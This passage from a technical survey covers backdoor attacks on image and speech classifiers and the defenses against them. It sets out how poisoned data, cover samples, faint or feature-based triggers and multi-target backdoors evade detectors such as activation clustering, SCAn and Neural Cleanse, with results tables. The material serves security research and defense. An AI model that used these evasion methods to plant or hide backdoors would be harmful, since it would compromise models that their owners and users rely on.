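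The attack has no label mapping in the sense used so far, because a picture containing both an airplane and an automobile has no single true class. In one respect it should be easier to confine than a source-specific backdoor, since the training set already contains thousands of correctly labeled airplanes and automobiles, which partly serve as cover samples without any effort from the attacker. However, they do not stop the network from reacting to the visible seam between the two halves of a blend, which would make the backdoor work on blends of any two classes. Some false triggers are also unavoidable, because an ordinary photograph of an automobile parked beside an airplane contains the trigger.

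Wang, Gao and colleagues borrowed Lin and colleagues' blending methods for the version of CASSOCK that uses target-class features. But they blend those features into a source image, and they still rely on cover samples to keep the backdoor from working on other classes.

### Backdoors that depend on a shared attribute

In all the attacks so far, the trigger works on whole classes. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make the trigger work only on inputs with a feature that some members of many classes share. For example, a face-recognition system might identify anyone who shows the trigger as the administrator, but only if they are smiling. They call this a horizontal class backdoor because it cuts across the classes, and they group all-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific backdoors together as "vertical" ones. The shared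 feature has to be irrelevant to the main task, like a smile in face recognition or rain in road-sign recognition.

Cover samples work much as they do in TaCT. Poison samples are triggered images that have the feature and carry the target label, and cover samples are triggered images without the feature that keep their own labels. Ma and colleagues measure two kinds of failure, in which the trigger works on images without the feature or the feature activates the backdoor without the trigger. The table shows results for an attacker who supplies data but does not control training. The trigger is a white square. Poison and cover samples, in equal numbers, together make up 12% of the training set for GTSRB and 15% for the other datasets. The CelebA task is to recognise 200 celebrities.

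| Dataset and feature | Attack success | Trigger without the feature | Feature without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black paper | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB, rain | 98.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| CelebA, eyeglasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| CelebA, smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 3.9% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that eyeglasses are easier to learn than smiles because they are in the middle of the face, a region that a face-recognition network already uses. Smiles are harder because the network has to retain information that the main task doesn't need. In the fixed-shift model, a source-specific trigger can use the source class's own logit, but no logit corresponds to smiling.

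The 7.5% rate for eyeglasses is a weakness of the attack. The network chooses among 200 celebrities, so it would almost never pick one particular person through ordinary mistakes. It was therefore treating glasses as a partial trigger. Even an owner who had never seen the white square could notice that the network keeps identifying people with glasses as the same celebrity.

Whether this is a new type of backdoor depends partly on what counts as a trigger. One could describe it as an all-to-one backdoor with a two-part trigger, the square and the smile, whose cover samples teach the network to require both parts. Ma and colleagues reject this kind of description for their own attack because, they argue, a trigger is something the attacker adds to the input, while the smile is already there. They do apply it to Lin and colleagues' composite attack, which they regard as a new trigger rather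 than a new backdoor. They also report a version of their own attack that requires the trigger, the shared feature and membership of particular classes.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of speech recognition, uses the source itself as the trigger instead of an added pattern, so that one chosen person's voice makes the system suppress the transcript. To measure false triggers, the researchers tested 320 clips of other people for each target speaker. False triggers were rare overall but concentrated in a few people. On one model, all 22 false triggers among speakers with the target's accent came from two voices. As with image classes, a low average would hide this concentration. Some similar-sounding voices set off the backdoor more often than others, but a numerical measure of similarity did not fully explain which ones.

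### Why covers are cheap in some experiments and costly in others

Wang, Gao and colleagues found that changing the ratio of covers to poison moves attack success and false triggering in the same direction. Adding more of both can raise success while reducing false triggering. Ma and colleagues tested this with their rain attack on GTSRB, using equal numbers of poison and cover images. At 1% of the training set, about 200 images of each kind, the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time and the trigger worked on 21.5% of images without rain. At 4%, about 780 of each, success was around 92% and false triggering was under 5%. An attacker can therefore improve both rates by adding more images, and has to choose between them only when images are limited.

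This fits the main disagreement, since Tang and colleagues had about 800 poison samples from their source class, while the *OmClic* test had only 50, and 50 cover samples could counteract those with nearly equal influence. In a source-specific attack, the size of the source class limits the amount of poison unless the attacker adds new images. PubFig has about 82 training images per person and GTSRB about 900 per class. Labeled Faces in the Wild averages fewer than three per person, and the baseline did worst on that dataset.

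The baseline's poor result on GTSRB may have the same cause. Wang, Gao and colleagues used 5% of the images for poison and 5% for covers, but they don't specify which images the percentages refer to. Shares of up to 60% only make sense relative to the source class, and they state that they used as many covers as poison samples. If both percentages refer to the source class, the baseline used about 45 of each on GTSRB, and its false-trigger rate of 15.1% is close to the 12.1% that Tang and colleagues measured with about 40 covers. However, the algorithm printed by Wang, Gao and colleagues takes the covers as a share of all the remaining classes, which would give nearly 1,900 covers and make the 15.1% rate hard to explain.

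The number of classes seems to matter less. The baseline's false-trigger rate was almost the same on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, as on GTSRB, which has 43. The highest rates, in *T-Backdoor*, came from a ten-class task on which the network was only 67% accurate. How well the network tells the source class from the others probably matters more. When Wang, Gao and colleagues replaced an eight-layer network with the 50-layer ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, success rose slightly and false triggering fell.

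The effect of the trigger type is harder to separate from that of the other factors. The two experiments with the steepest trade-off both used sunglasses on faces, which cover part of what identifies a person. A network that cannot identify the wearer cannot apply a rule that depends on the wearer's identity. But both experiments also had few images per person, and nobody has varied the trigger and the number of images separately. Yansong Gao and Zhi Zhang also worked on both experiments, so the two are not fully independent evidence that the trade-off is general.

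An attacker who controls training can avoid most false triggering. Ma and colleagues assumed this control and added loss terms that penalise false triggering directly. Success on the smile backdoor rose from 92.6% to 99.2%, and the rate at which the trigger worked without a smile fell from 9.6% to 0.4%. They first trained the network to ignore the trigger on images without the required feature, then fine-tuned it to respond to the trigger on images with the feature, because doing both in one step gave unstable results.

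## Studies of internal representations, and detection by decomposing them

Cover samples stop a trigger from working on the wrong classes, and they also change how the network represents the poison samples. This second effect matters to any defender who has the training data, because they can train a network on it, record the network's representation of every training image, and look for the poison in those representations. A poison sample and a clean image of the target class have the same label, but the network may reach that label in different ways, and then its activations will differ.

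### Why poison sits apart from the target class

Tang and colleagues projected the representations in their traffic-sign networks onto the first two principal components, the two directions in which the representations vary most. In a network with an ordinary source-agnostic backdoor, triggered signs from two source classes partly merged but stayed clearly apart from genuine target-class signs, although the network gave both groups the same label. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger largely determines a poison sample's representation.

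Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain the gap differently. They argue that the network recognises both the source class and the trigger in a poison sample, so the sample's activations should somewhat resemble those of its source class. A backdoored network must still separate clean source images from clean target images, which also keeps the poison away from the clean target images. They tested this on MNIST by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and giving triggered 4s, 5s and 6s that label. In a three-dimensional projection, the poison samples lay together near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The genuine 7s, 8s and 9s were much harder to tell apart from one another, probably because the network never had to separate them.

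The fixed-shift model described earlier is consistent with both accounts. If the trigger adds the same vector to every representation, a triggered image moves from its own class's usual position by that vector. The last layer assigns the image to the target class wherever the target's logit is the largest. That region is large, so there is little pressure during training to move the poisoned images all the way to the clean target images. Poisoned images from different sources look much alike if the shift is large compared with the distances between classes, as in Tang and colleagues' projection, and stay near their sources if it is small, as in the digit experiment.

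### Clustering each class separately

Activation clustering, the defense that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues built on this idea, needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect images, sorts the representations by label, and compresses each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis. An algorithm called 2-means then splits each class into two groups. It does this whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to judge the split. The paper offers three ways to do so:

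- Compare the sizes of the groups. When 15% of a digit class was poison, the split was 15 to 85. Clean classes usually split more evenly, and at worst 30 to 70.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes 0.15 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
- Train a new network without one of the groups and let it label the missing images. A clean group mostly gets its original label back, while a poison group mostly gets the label of its source class.

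Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend the third check, although it requires an extra training run. The other two failed on a class of warning signs that contained poisoned images of stop signs and speed limit signs. The clustering separated the poisoned images perfectly, but the silhouette score was 0.09 with or without them, and the 29-to-71 split resembled that of some clean classes.

Their main MNIST experiment also tested activation clustering against an all-to-all backdoor, because its poison labels followed the cyclic shift, with triggered 3s labelled as 4s, for example. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poison from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels the same way reached only 58.6%. Activation clustering examines one class at a time, so it doesn't matter how many other classes contain poison. The network had to recognise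 each digit before shifting its label, but this evidently did not force the activations for triggered 3s to cluster with those for genuine 4s.

MNIST is an easy dataset and 10% is a lot of poison, so the result may not hold for small amounts of poison in harder images. The method again found all the poison in the paper's road-sign experiment, where triggered stop signs were relabelled as speed limits. That attack used a single source class and no cover samples.

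Spectral signatures, a defense that Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, scores each image instead of splitting the class. It finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and measures how far each image lies from the class average along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images, usually 1.5 times the expected number of poison samples.

The method works if the poison creates the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share p of a class is poison, and the centre of the poison lies D standard deviations from the centre of the clean images. The poison then adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two centres, where the clean images alone have a variance of 1. With 150 poison samples among 5,000 clean images, D must be about 6 for the poison to double this variance. The method can easily miss a smaller gap if the class varies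 more in some other direction, such as background colour.

### What cover samples do to the clusters

Tang and colleagues projected the target-class representations of a network attacked with TaCT, their attack that uses cover samples, and found that the poisoned and clean images overlapped. The cover samples make the network rely on the source class as well as the trigger, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation.

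To measure TaCT's effect on activation clustering, they trained 1,376 networks on GTSRB, covering all 43 target classes with 32 triggers for each. Each training set contained 800 poison samples and 400 cover samples. They set the detection threshold so that the defense caught 95% of the infected classes, and counted how many clean classes it flagged. Activation clustering flagged no clean classes against ordinary source-agnostic backdoors, but flagged 77.5% of them against TaCT, or about 33 of the 42 in each network. They say that spectral signatures also fails, but give no figures.

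The poison and clean images mingle in the projection, but they may still be separable in the full representation, which has 512 dimensions in the traffic-sign network. Principal components are the directions in which the images vary most, and the poison may differ from the clean images in a direction where neither group varies much. Tang and colleagues designed their own defense to find such differences.

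### SCAn step by step

The defense, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), uses all the classes to learn how images within a class normally vary, then checks whether each class looks like one group of images or two.

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the representation r of every training image, and of every image in a smaller set that the defender trusts.

2. SCAn treats each representation as a sum, r = μ + ε. The identity μ is the same for all images of a class, and the variation ε differs from image to image. For a face, μ would hold the person's features and ε the pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero. The covariance matrix of μ, here called B, describes the differences between classes, and the covariance matrix of ε, here called W, describes the differences within a class. W is assumed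 to be the same for every class.

3. The trusted images supply B and W. An expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess at both matrices, computes the most likely μ and ε for the trusted images, recalculates the matrices from these values, and repeats.

4. SCAn estimates the identity of each suspect class from its m images. The paper's formula simplifies to μ = B(mB + W)⁻¹(r₁ + … + rₘ). In one dimension with B = W, this is the ordinary average multiplied by m/(m + 1), so for a class with hundreds of images it is practically the average.

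5. SCAn splits each class into two groups, starting from a random assignment. It estimates an identity for each group, μ₁ and μ₂, and computes the vector v = W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). An image goes to group 1 if vᵀr is above the midpoint ½(μ₁ᵀW⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀW⁻¹μ₂), and otherwise to group 2. SCAn then estimates the two identities again and repeats until the groups settle.

6. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two descriptions of the class. Both use the same W, so the test statistic J reduces to a difference between squared distances, added up over the images of the class: J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀW⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀW⁻¹(r − μⱼ)], where μⱼ is the identity of the group that the image belongs to.

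7. SCAn flags a class if its J is an outlier among the classes. The score is J* = |J − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD), where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the J values from their median, and the threshold is e², about 7.39.

The inequality in step 5 points the other way in the paper, which would swap the names of the two groups in each round but leave the split unchanged.

The matrix W⁻¹ makes SCAn more sensitive than a projection. It shrinks differences in directions where images of the same class vary a lot and enlarges them where such images vary little. A small but consistent difference between poison and clean images can therefore affect the result more than a large difference in lighting.

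When the identities are plain averages, J equals m × p(1 − p) × D², where p is the share of images in one group and D is the distance between the two centres, measured in units of the normal within-class variation. A class of 1,000 images with 200 poison samples whose centre lies 3 units away has J = 1,440. A clean class of 1,000 images still has a J of about 640, because cutting a single normal distribution through the middle also brings images closer to a centre on average. This value is higher when the representation has many dimensions, because there are more possible cuts to choose from. A defender therefore needs to compare J with its value for clean classes, and SCAn takes this baseline from the other classes.

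Tang and colleagues justify the last step with Wilks' theorem, under which J would follow a χ² distribution with k degrees of freedom. They subtract k from J and divide by √(2k) before comparing the classes. If k is the same for every class, both operations cancel out of J*, so the verdict depends only on how a class compares with the others. Under the formula, large clean classes also score higher than small ones, which could matter when class sizes are unequal.

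### How well SCAn worked

Tang and colleagues ran SCAn and activation clustering on the same attacked networks, including 320 on CIFAR-10 for each type of backdoor. They gave SCAn 1,000 trusted images in each case. The table gives the share of clean classes that each defense flagged when it caught 95% or 99% of the infected ones.

| Defense and attack | GTSRB, 95% caught | GTSRB, 99% caught | CIFAR-10, 95% caught | CIFAR-10, 99% caught |
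|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, source-agnostic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering, TaCT | 77.5% | 90.6% | 21.1% | 47.8% |
| SCAn, source-agnostic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, TaCT | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

A rate of 0.15% on GTSRB amounts to one false alarm in about 16 networks. SCAn also detected TaCT with four kinds of trigger on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a face dataset with over 600,000 identities. On GTSRB, the representations mingled most when the trigger was small and in the middle of the image, but SCAn still found the target class when the trigger was a two-by-two-pixel box there.

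SCAn can also check images one at a time while a network is in use. It adds each new image to the class that the network predicts, splits that class into two groups again, and rejects the image if the class is an outlier and the image falls in the group with fewer trusted images. When set to detect 95% of TaCT inputs, it rejected 0.32% of harmless images on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. According to Tang and colleagues, the method needs about 50 triggered images before it works reliably, so an attacker who needs the backdoor only a few times would probably succeed.

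The experiments with TaCT usually used a trusted set 10% the size of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough for SCAn to identify the target class. SCAn also kept working until more than 17% of the trusted images in each class were poisoned. These requirements are modest for a company that has collected its own test images, but harder to meet for a defender who receives only a finished network, because SCAn needs images that carry the trigger.

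### When many classes contain poison

The outlier step assumes that most classes are clean. If more than half of the classes contain poison, the median J belongs to an infected class. The infected classes then look normal, and SCAn may flag the clean classes for scoring too low, because J* uses the absolute difference from the median.

Tang and colleagues tested this with attacks that use many triggers, each with its own target class. With 1% of the data as the trusted set, SCAn began to miss infected classes at eight triggers. More trusted data helped, and with a random 18% of GTSRB, SCAn found all the infected classes when 21 of the 43 were targets. They argue that an attack on more than half of the classes would be noticeable. On ImageNet, such an attack cut the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, and triggered images reached their target only 58.4% of the time, down from 99.3%.

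This argument does not apply to a backdoor with a single trigger and several targets. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues, all-to-X networks with two, five or ten targets had clean accuracy within half a point of an unattacked network's, a difference the owner would not notice. The comparison with Tang and colleagues' test is rough, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and an attack with over 500 triggers probably also needs far more mislabelled images. But the loss of accuracy in their test seems to come from the number of triggers and the amount of poison, and a single-trigger attack can infect every class without many triggers or much poison.

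For CIFAR-10, the formula for J* suggests that SCAn could still find an all-to-X backdoor with two targets, since eight of the ten classes would be clean. With five targets, the median falls between the clean and infected scores. With ten, each class contains a similar share of poison from one other class, so all ten should score alike. Adding targets also weakens the evidence within each class, because J is roughly proportional to the number of poison samples there, and an attacker with a fixed number of them has to divide them among the targets.

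These are predictions from the method, not measurements. Tang and colleagues did not test a single-trigger attack with several targets, and the six defenses that Wang, Tian and colleagues tested did not include SCAn, activation clustering or spectral signatures. Activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned images in the all-to-all attack on MNIST, where SCAn's outlier step should have failed, so the weakness seems to lie in the comparison between classes rather than in the representations. A defender could try to avoid it by using the trusted images to estimate J for a clean version of each class, but this would need enough trusted images in every class.

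### Does every class vary in the same way?

SCAn also assumes that images vary in the same way in every class. Tang and colleagues present this assumption as suitable for tasks like face and traffic-sign recognition, where any face can smile and any sign can be in shadow. The assumption is less plausible for ImageNet, where pictures of dogs vary in different ways from pictures of bridges. SCAn still worked there, probably because its threshold is high enough to tolerate moderate differences between classes.

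The MegaFace results include a mild violation of the assumption. Clean classes that included both baby and adult photographs of one person scored higher than other clean classes, but well below the infected ones. In SCAn's analysis, photographs of one person at two very different ages are a little like photographs of two people with the same label. Many such classes in a dataset would raise the median and spread of the scores, making a weakly poisoned class harder to find.

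### Attackers who plan for the defense

Tang and colleagues considered two ways an attacker might evade SCAn. One is to estimate W by training substitute networks and then design a trigger around it. To test this, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the W matrices of all 4,950 pairs. The typical difference between two matrices was about as large as a matrix itself, so an attacker can learn little about the victim's W from a substitute.

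The other attempt searched directly for a better trigger. In each round, a program poisoned the data with the current trigger, trained a network, ran SCAn, and adjusted the trigger in the direction that seemed to lower J*. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, J* had not fallen meaningfully.

Neither test rules out simpler methods. Two networks with different starting weights arrange their neurons differently, so their W matrices can look unrelated even if both networks separate the poison equally well, and an attacker may not need to know W. The search changed only the trigger's appearance and kept the rest of the TaCT recipe, which puts the same trigger on poison and cover samples.

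Wang, Gao and colleagues changed that part of the recipe in CASSOCK and tested SCAn on 100 poisoned datasets for each attack. The table gives the share in which SCAn found the poison.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the same trigger on poison and covers | 64% | 61% |
| Faint trigger on poison, opaque on covers | 35% | 31% |
| Trigger made of target-class features | 3% | 0% |
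| Both changes combined | 0% | 0% |

They explain the last two rows by the contents of the trigger, which give poisoned inputs the identity of the target class, so SCAn finds one group instead of two. This result is weaker evidence against SCAn than it looks, because these two attacks need control over training, and SCAn is meant for an owner who collects data from others but trains the network alone. The faint-trigger attack needs control over only the data, and it cut detection roughly in half.

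SCAn missed even the baseline in more than a third of the datasets, although it had detected almost every TaCT attack in Tang and colleagues' tests. The amount of poison may explain part of the gap. If Wang, Gao and colleagues' 5% refers to the source class, their datasets had about 250 poison samples on CIFAR-10 and 45 on GTSRB, compared with 1,000 and 800 in Tang and colleagues' tests. J would shrink in proportion to the number of poison samples. Wang, Gao and colleagues also do not report how often SCAn flags clean classes, so a different threshold might have detected more attacks.

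### Whether the poison has to be separable at all

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who can only supply data has to leave a separate cluster. They first tested known attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poison samples each. Poison from TaCT, a source-specific backdoor, separated visibly when they trained the network with standard data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. The silhouette score between the poison and the clean images of the target class was 0.29 for TaCT, 0.47 for an ordinary patch backdoor and 0.26 for a blended pattern. By this measure, TaCT was harder to separate than the patch but no harder than the blended all-to-one trigger.

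They then built two attacks, which they call adaptive. Both are all-to-one in effect, but a large share of the triggered training images keep their correct labels, as cover samples do. These images come from all classes at random, so the network cannot learn a simple rule about which triggered images to relabel. The poison samples also carry weaker and more varied triggers than the one the attacker uses later. The table shows the share of poison samples each defense removed, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE is a later method related to spectral signatures that uses robust statistics.

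| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, all-to-one | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| TaCT | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, blended pattern | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SCAn found all the TaCT poison and none of the blended all-to-one poison. This fits its purpose but contradicts Tang and colleagues' report that it also detects blended triggers. Activation clustering's 33.1% against TaCT probably means it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. Removing only part of the poison can also fail to stop the attack. After spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the TaCT poison, about 56 poison samples remained, and a network trained on the cleaned data still had an attack success rate of 96.4%.

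The share of clean images that each defense discards may indicate how it would handle several target classes. On unpoisoned data, spectral signatures discarded 15.0% of the images and SPECTRE 1.5%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so spectral signatures apparently took the same number of images from every class, while SPECTRE took them from only one. If SPECTRE works this way, it would leave nine-tenths of the poison of an all-to-all backdoor in the training set. Spectral signatures would at least search every class, but would also discard clean images from all of them.

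Hiding the poison also made the adaptive attacks less successful. The blended version succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% when no triggered image kept its correct label. Raising the number of correctly labelled triggered images from 150 to 450 lowered the success rate to 56.5%. Using 1,000 poison samples instead of 150 made the attacks much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues found that a linear boundary fitted with knowledge of the true labels could still partly separate the poison from the clean images. An attacker with access only to the data therefore made the difference between poisoned and clean images too small for these four defenses without removing it entirely.

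The adaptive attacks work on images of every class, so poison can mix with the target class even when the backdoor is not source-specific. Like TaCT, they include triggered images with correct labels, which force the network to use other features besides the trigger. An all-to-all attack has no such images, though the label it assigns also depends on the image's original class. Only one of these tests, on MNIST, included an all-to-all attack, and its poison stayed separate.

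*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* measures how strongly pairs of activations, including activations raised to higher powers, occur together in an image, instead of looking for two clusters. It learns the normal range of these values for each class from clean images, and treats an input as suspicious if its values fall outside the range for its predicted class. A poison sample whose representation lies close to those of clean images may still combine its activations in an unusual way. Because the check compares an image with clean images of only one class, in principle it does not need most of the other classes to be free of poison, but the defender needs clean images of every class.

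## Tests of trigger inversion and its search for an outlying target label

A defender who downloads a finished network does not have the training data, so they cannot search it for poison samples and must find the backdoor in the network itself. Trigger inversion, a common approach, searches for a small pattern that makes the network output a given label whatever the image shows. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that many later detectors build on. This version requires the network, some correctly labelled clean images and computing power.

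The search for an outlying label is based on how all-to-one backdoors work. If a small white square turns every digit into a 4, then a search for the smallest change that turns every digit into a 4 should find something no larger than the square. Turning every digit into a 5 takes a much larger change, because it has to hide the features that identify the other digits. A label that needs an unusually small change is therefore probably the attacker's target.

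### How Neural Cleanse scores a label

1. The defender picks a label t and treats it as a possible target.
2. A search looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that change each pixel x into x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern.
3. The search minimises ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for giving the changed image the label t. The second contains the mask's L1 norm, the sum of its values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to t.
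4. The defender repeats this for all K labels, then takes the median of the K norms and the median absolute deviation (MAD) from it. Each label's anomaly index is |norm − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD).
5. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

SCAn uses the same statistic on its own scores, with a much higher threshold.

Suppose the ten norms are 100, 96, 104, 92, 108, 98, 102, 94, 106 and 20. The median is 99. The absolute deviations from it are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 79, and their median is 5, which gives a scaled deviation of 7.4. The last label has an index of 79 ÷ 7.4, or about 10.7, and no other label's index exceeds 1.3. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the last label would lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because its small norm lowers the mean to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24.5.

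Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six all-to-one networks, four they had poisoned themselves and two attacked face-recognition networks from earlier work. The highest index was above 3 in every attacked network and below 2 in every clean one. In the networks they had poisoned, the search recovered patterns that looked like the real triggers and lay in the same place. On MNIST the trigger was a 4×4 white square with a norm of 16, and the search found a pattern with a norm of 12. The method also flagged labels that were not targets in two of the attacked networks, including 23 in a network that recognises 1,283 people.

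Later tests found failures even on all-to-one backdoors with small triggers. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that the index cannot detect backdoors in a network with two classes. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both deviations are equal and the index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67. They also tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures with CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, training a clean and a backdoored network for each of the eight combinations. It was right about both networks in only one combination, flagged both in two, and flagged neither in the other five. When it misses an all-to-all backdoor in a deep network, the all-to-all mapping may therefore not be the cause.

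### Why several targets defeat the search

In an all-to-all backdoor on ten classes, the trigger sends only one class to each label. It turns cats into deer, for example, but birds into cats and dogs into frogs. A search for a pattern that sends everything to "deer" would gain little from this trigger, which moves only 11% of the images from the other classes, while the search requires more than 99%. The search has to find a pattern that looks like a deer, as it would in a clean network. The same happens for every label, so all the norms stay roughly the same as in a clean network.

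Sharing targets among groups of classes gives the search only limited help. In an all-to-X backdoor with two targets, the trigger may send half the classes to "truck", but the inverted pattern must also move the other half, and its size depends largely on the classes that are hardest to move. A source-specific backdoor causes the same problem. With one source class among the 43 in GTSRB, the trigger moves only one of the 42 non-target classes, or 2.4% of their images if the classes are equally large.

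### Why a median fails when half the labels are targets

An attacker can also give each target label its own trigger. Each trigger works on every class, so the search easily finds a small pattern for each infected label. The difficulty is in the outlier test. The table continues the example above, replacing more of the large norms with small ones between 18 and 28.

| Infected labels (of 10) | Median norm | Scaled deviation | Index of the smallest norm |
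|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 94 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 61 | 57.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 27 | 11.9 | 0.8 |

With four infected labels, the test still flags them all. With five, the median falls into the gap between small and large norms, and no label is much farther from it than the others. With six, the clean labels become the outliers, as could happen with SCAn. Their indices are about 6 or 7, but Neural Cleanse does not flag them because their norms are large and it flags only unusually small ones.

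Wang, Yao and colleagues ran this test with separate triggers and increased the number of infected labels until detection failed.

| Task | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

Detection failed well before half the labels were infected. Infected labels have large deviations, so they push the MAD towards the upper end of the clean labels' deviations. With 30% of labels infected, the MAD is at about the 71st percentile of the clean deviations instead of the 50th. When clean labels vary widely in how hard they are to reach, as they do in real data, the scaled MAD grows quickly and the indices of infected labels fall below 2.

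The search still worked in these networks. On GTSRB, the patterns it found for infected labels all had smaller norms than those for clean labels, and they looked like the real triggers, so a defender could have found the backdoors by inspecting them. Inspection fails when one trigger is used for all the targets, because there is then no small pattern for the search to find.

The authors assume that most labels are clean, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model. Their results weaken this argument. The networks for digits, traffic signs and PubFig faces could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. The average success rate dropped noticeably only on YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of the labels had a trigger. The argument also doesn't cover a single-trigger all-to-all backdoor, and neither does the similar argument for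 SCAn.

### The test on source-specific backdoors

Tang and colleagues ran the original Neural Cleanse code on the same 1,376 TaCT networks they used to test activation clustering. Neural Cleanse had detected an all-to-one backdoor in a network with the same architecture, so network depth cannot explain the outcome.

| | Target labels | Normal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Index above 2 | 89 | 3,096 |
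| Index of 2 or less | 1,287 | 54,696 |

The method flagged 6.5% of the target labels and 5.4% of the normal ones. It flagged two or three labels in an average network and 3,185 in total. Of these, 2.8% were targets, while picking labels at random would have been right 2.3% of the time. For this attack, the anomaly index therefore gives almost no information about which label the attacker chose.

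Tang and colleagues attribute the result to the trigger's weaker influence on the representation under TaCT. They also report that Neural Cleanse detects a trigger more easily when it makes the model assign more images from all classes to the target label. An attacker who fails to confine the backdoor to its source classes therefore makes it easier to detect.

### Searching every pair of classes

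The obvious fix is to search separately, for each ordered pair of classes (s, t), for a pattern that sends images of class s to label t. The real trigger is then a solution for every pair in the backdoor's mapping.

Searching each source-target pair separately also makes the median usable as a clean baseline, because an all-to-all backdoor infects only K of the K(K − 1) pairs, a share of 1/(K − 1).

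| Classes | Searches by label | Searches by pair | Pairs infected by an all-to-all backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

With ten or more classes, the infected pairs are a small minority, so an outlier test has a fair chance of finding them. Pairwise search does not help when there are only two or three classes.

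Searching every source-target pair takes much more computing time than searching every label. On YouTube Face, Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. The same network has 1.64 million pairs, which would take about nine months if each search took as long. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could cut the increase in computing time from a factor of K to a factor of log K, but they do not describe or test one. Such an algorithm would have to avoid searching over groups that mix source and non-source classes, because these groups have no small trigger, for the same reason the full set of classes has none.

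They tried the pairwise search on only one MNIST network, with one source class and one target class, and report that detection and repair both succeeded. They give no figures and do not say how the search behaves on clean networks.

False alarms on clean networks are the main difficulty with searching by class pair. Some classes resemble each other so closely that a clean network may need only a few changed pixels to take a cat for a dog. Searching by label hides these natural shortcuts because the pattern must also make the network classify trucks and ships as dogs. *UMD* measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by inverting a trigger for each of the 90 class pairs and applying an ordinary MAD-based outlier test to the trigger sizes. The test flagged all 40 attacked networks, including ten with an all-to-all backdoor, but it also flagged all ten clean networks, although the researchers had set it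 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Changing the confidence level did not solve the problem.

### Results of pairwise detectors

To test their CASSOCK attacks, Wang, Gao and colleagues extended Neural Cleanse to pairs of source and target classes and assumed the defender knew that any backdoor would be source-specific. For each setting, they inspected 100 attacked networks, each with a random source and target class.

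| Attack | CIFAR-10: detected | GTSRB: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, same trigger on poison and covers | 41% | 46% |
| Faint trigger on poison, opaque on covers | 22% | 25% |
| Trigger made of target-class features | 0% | 0% |
| Both changes combined | 0% | 0% |

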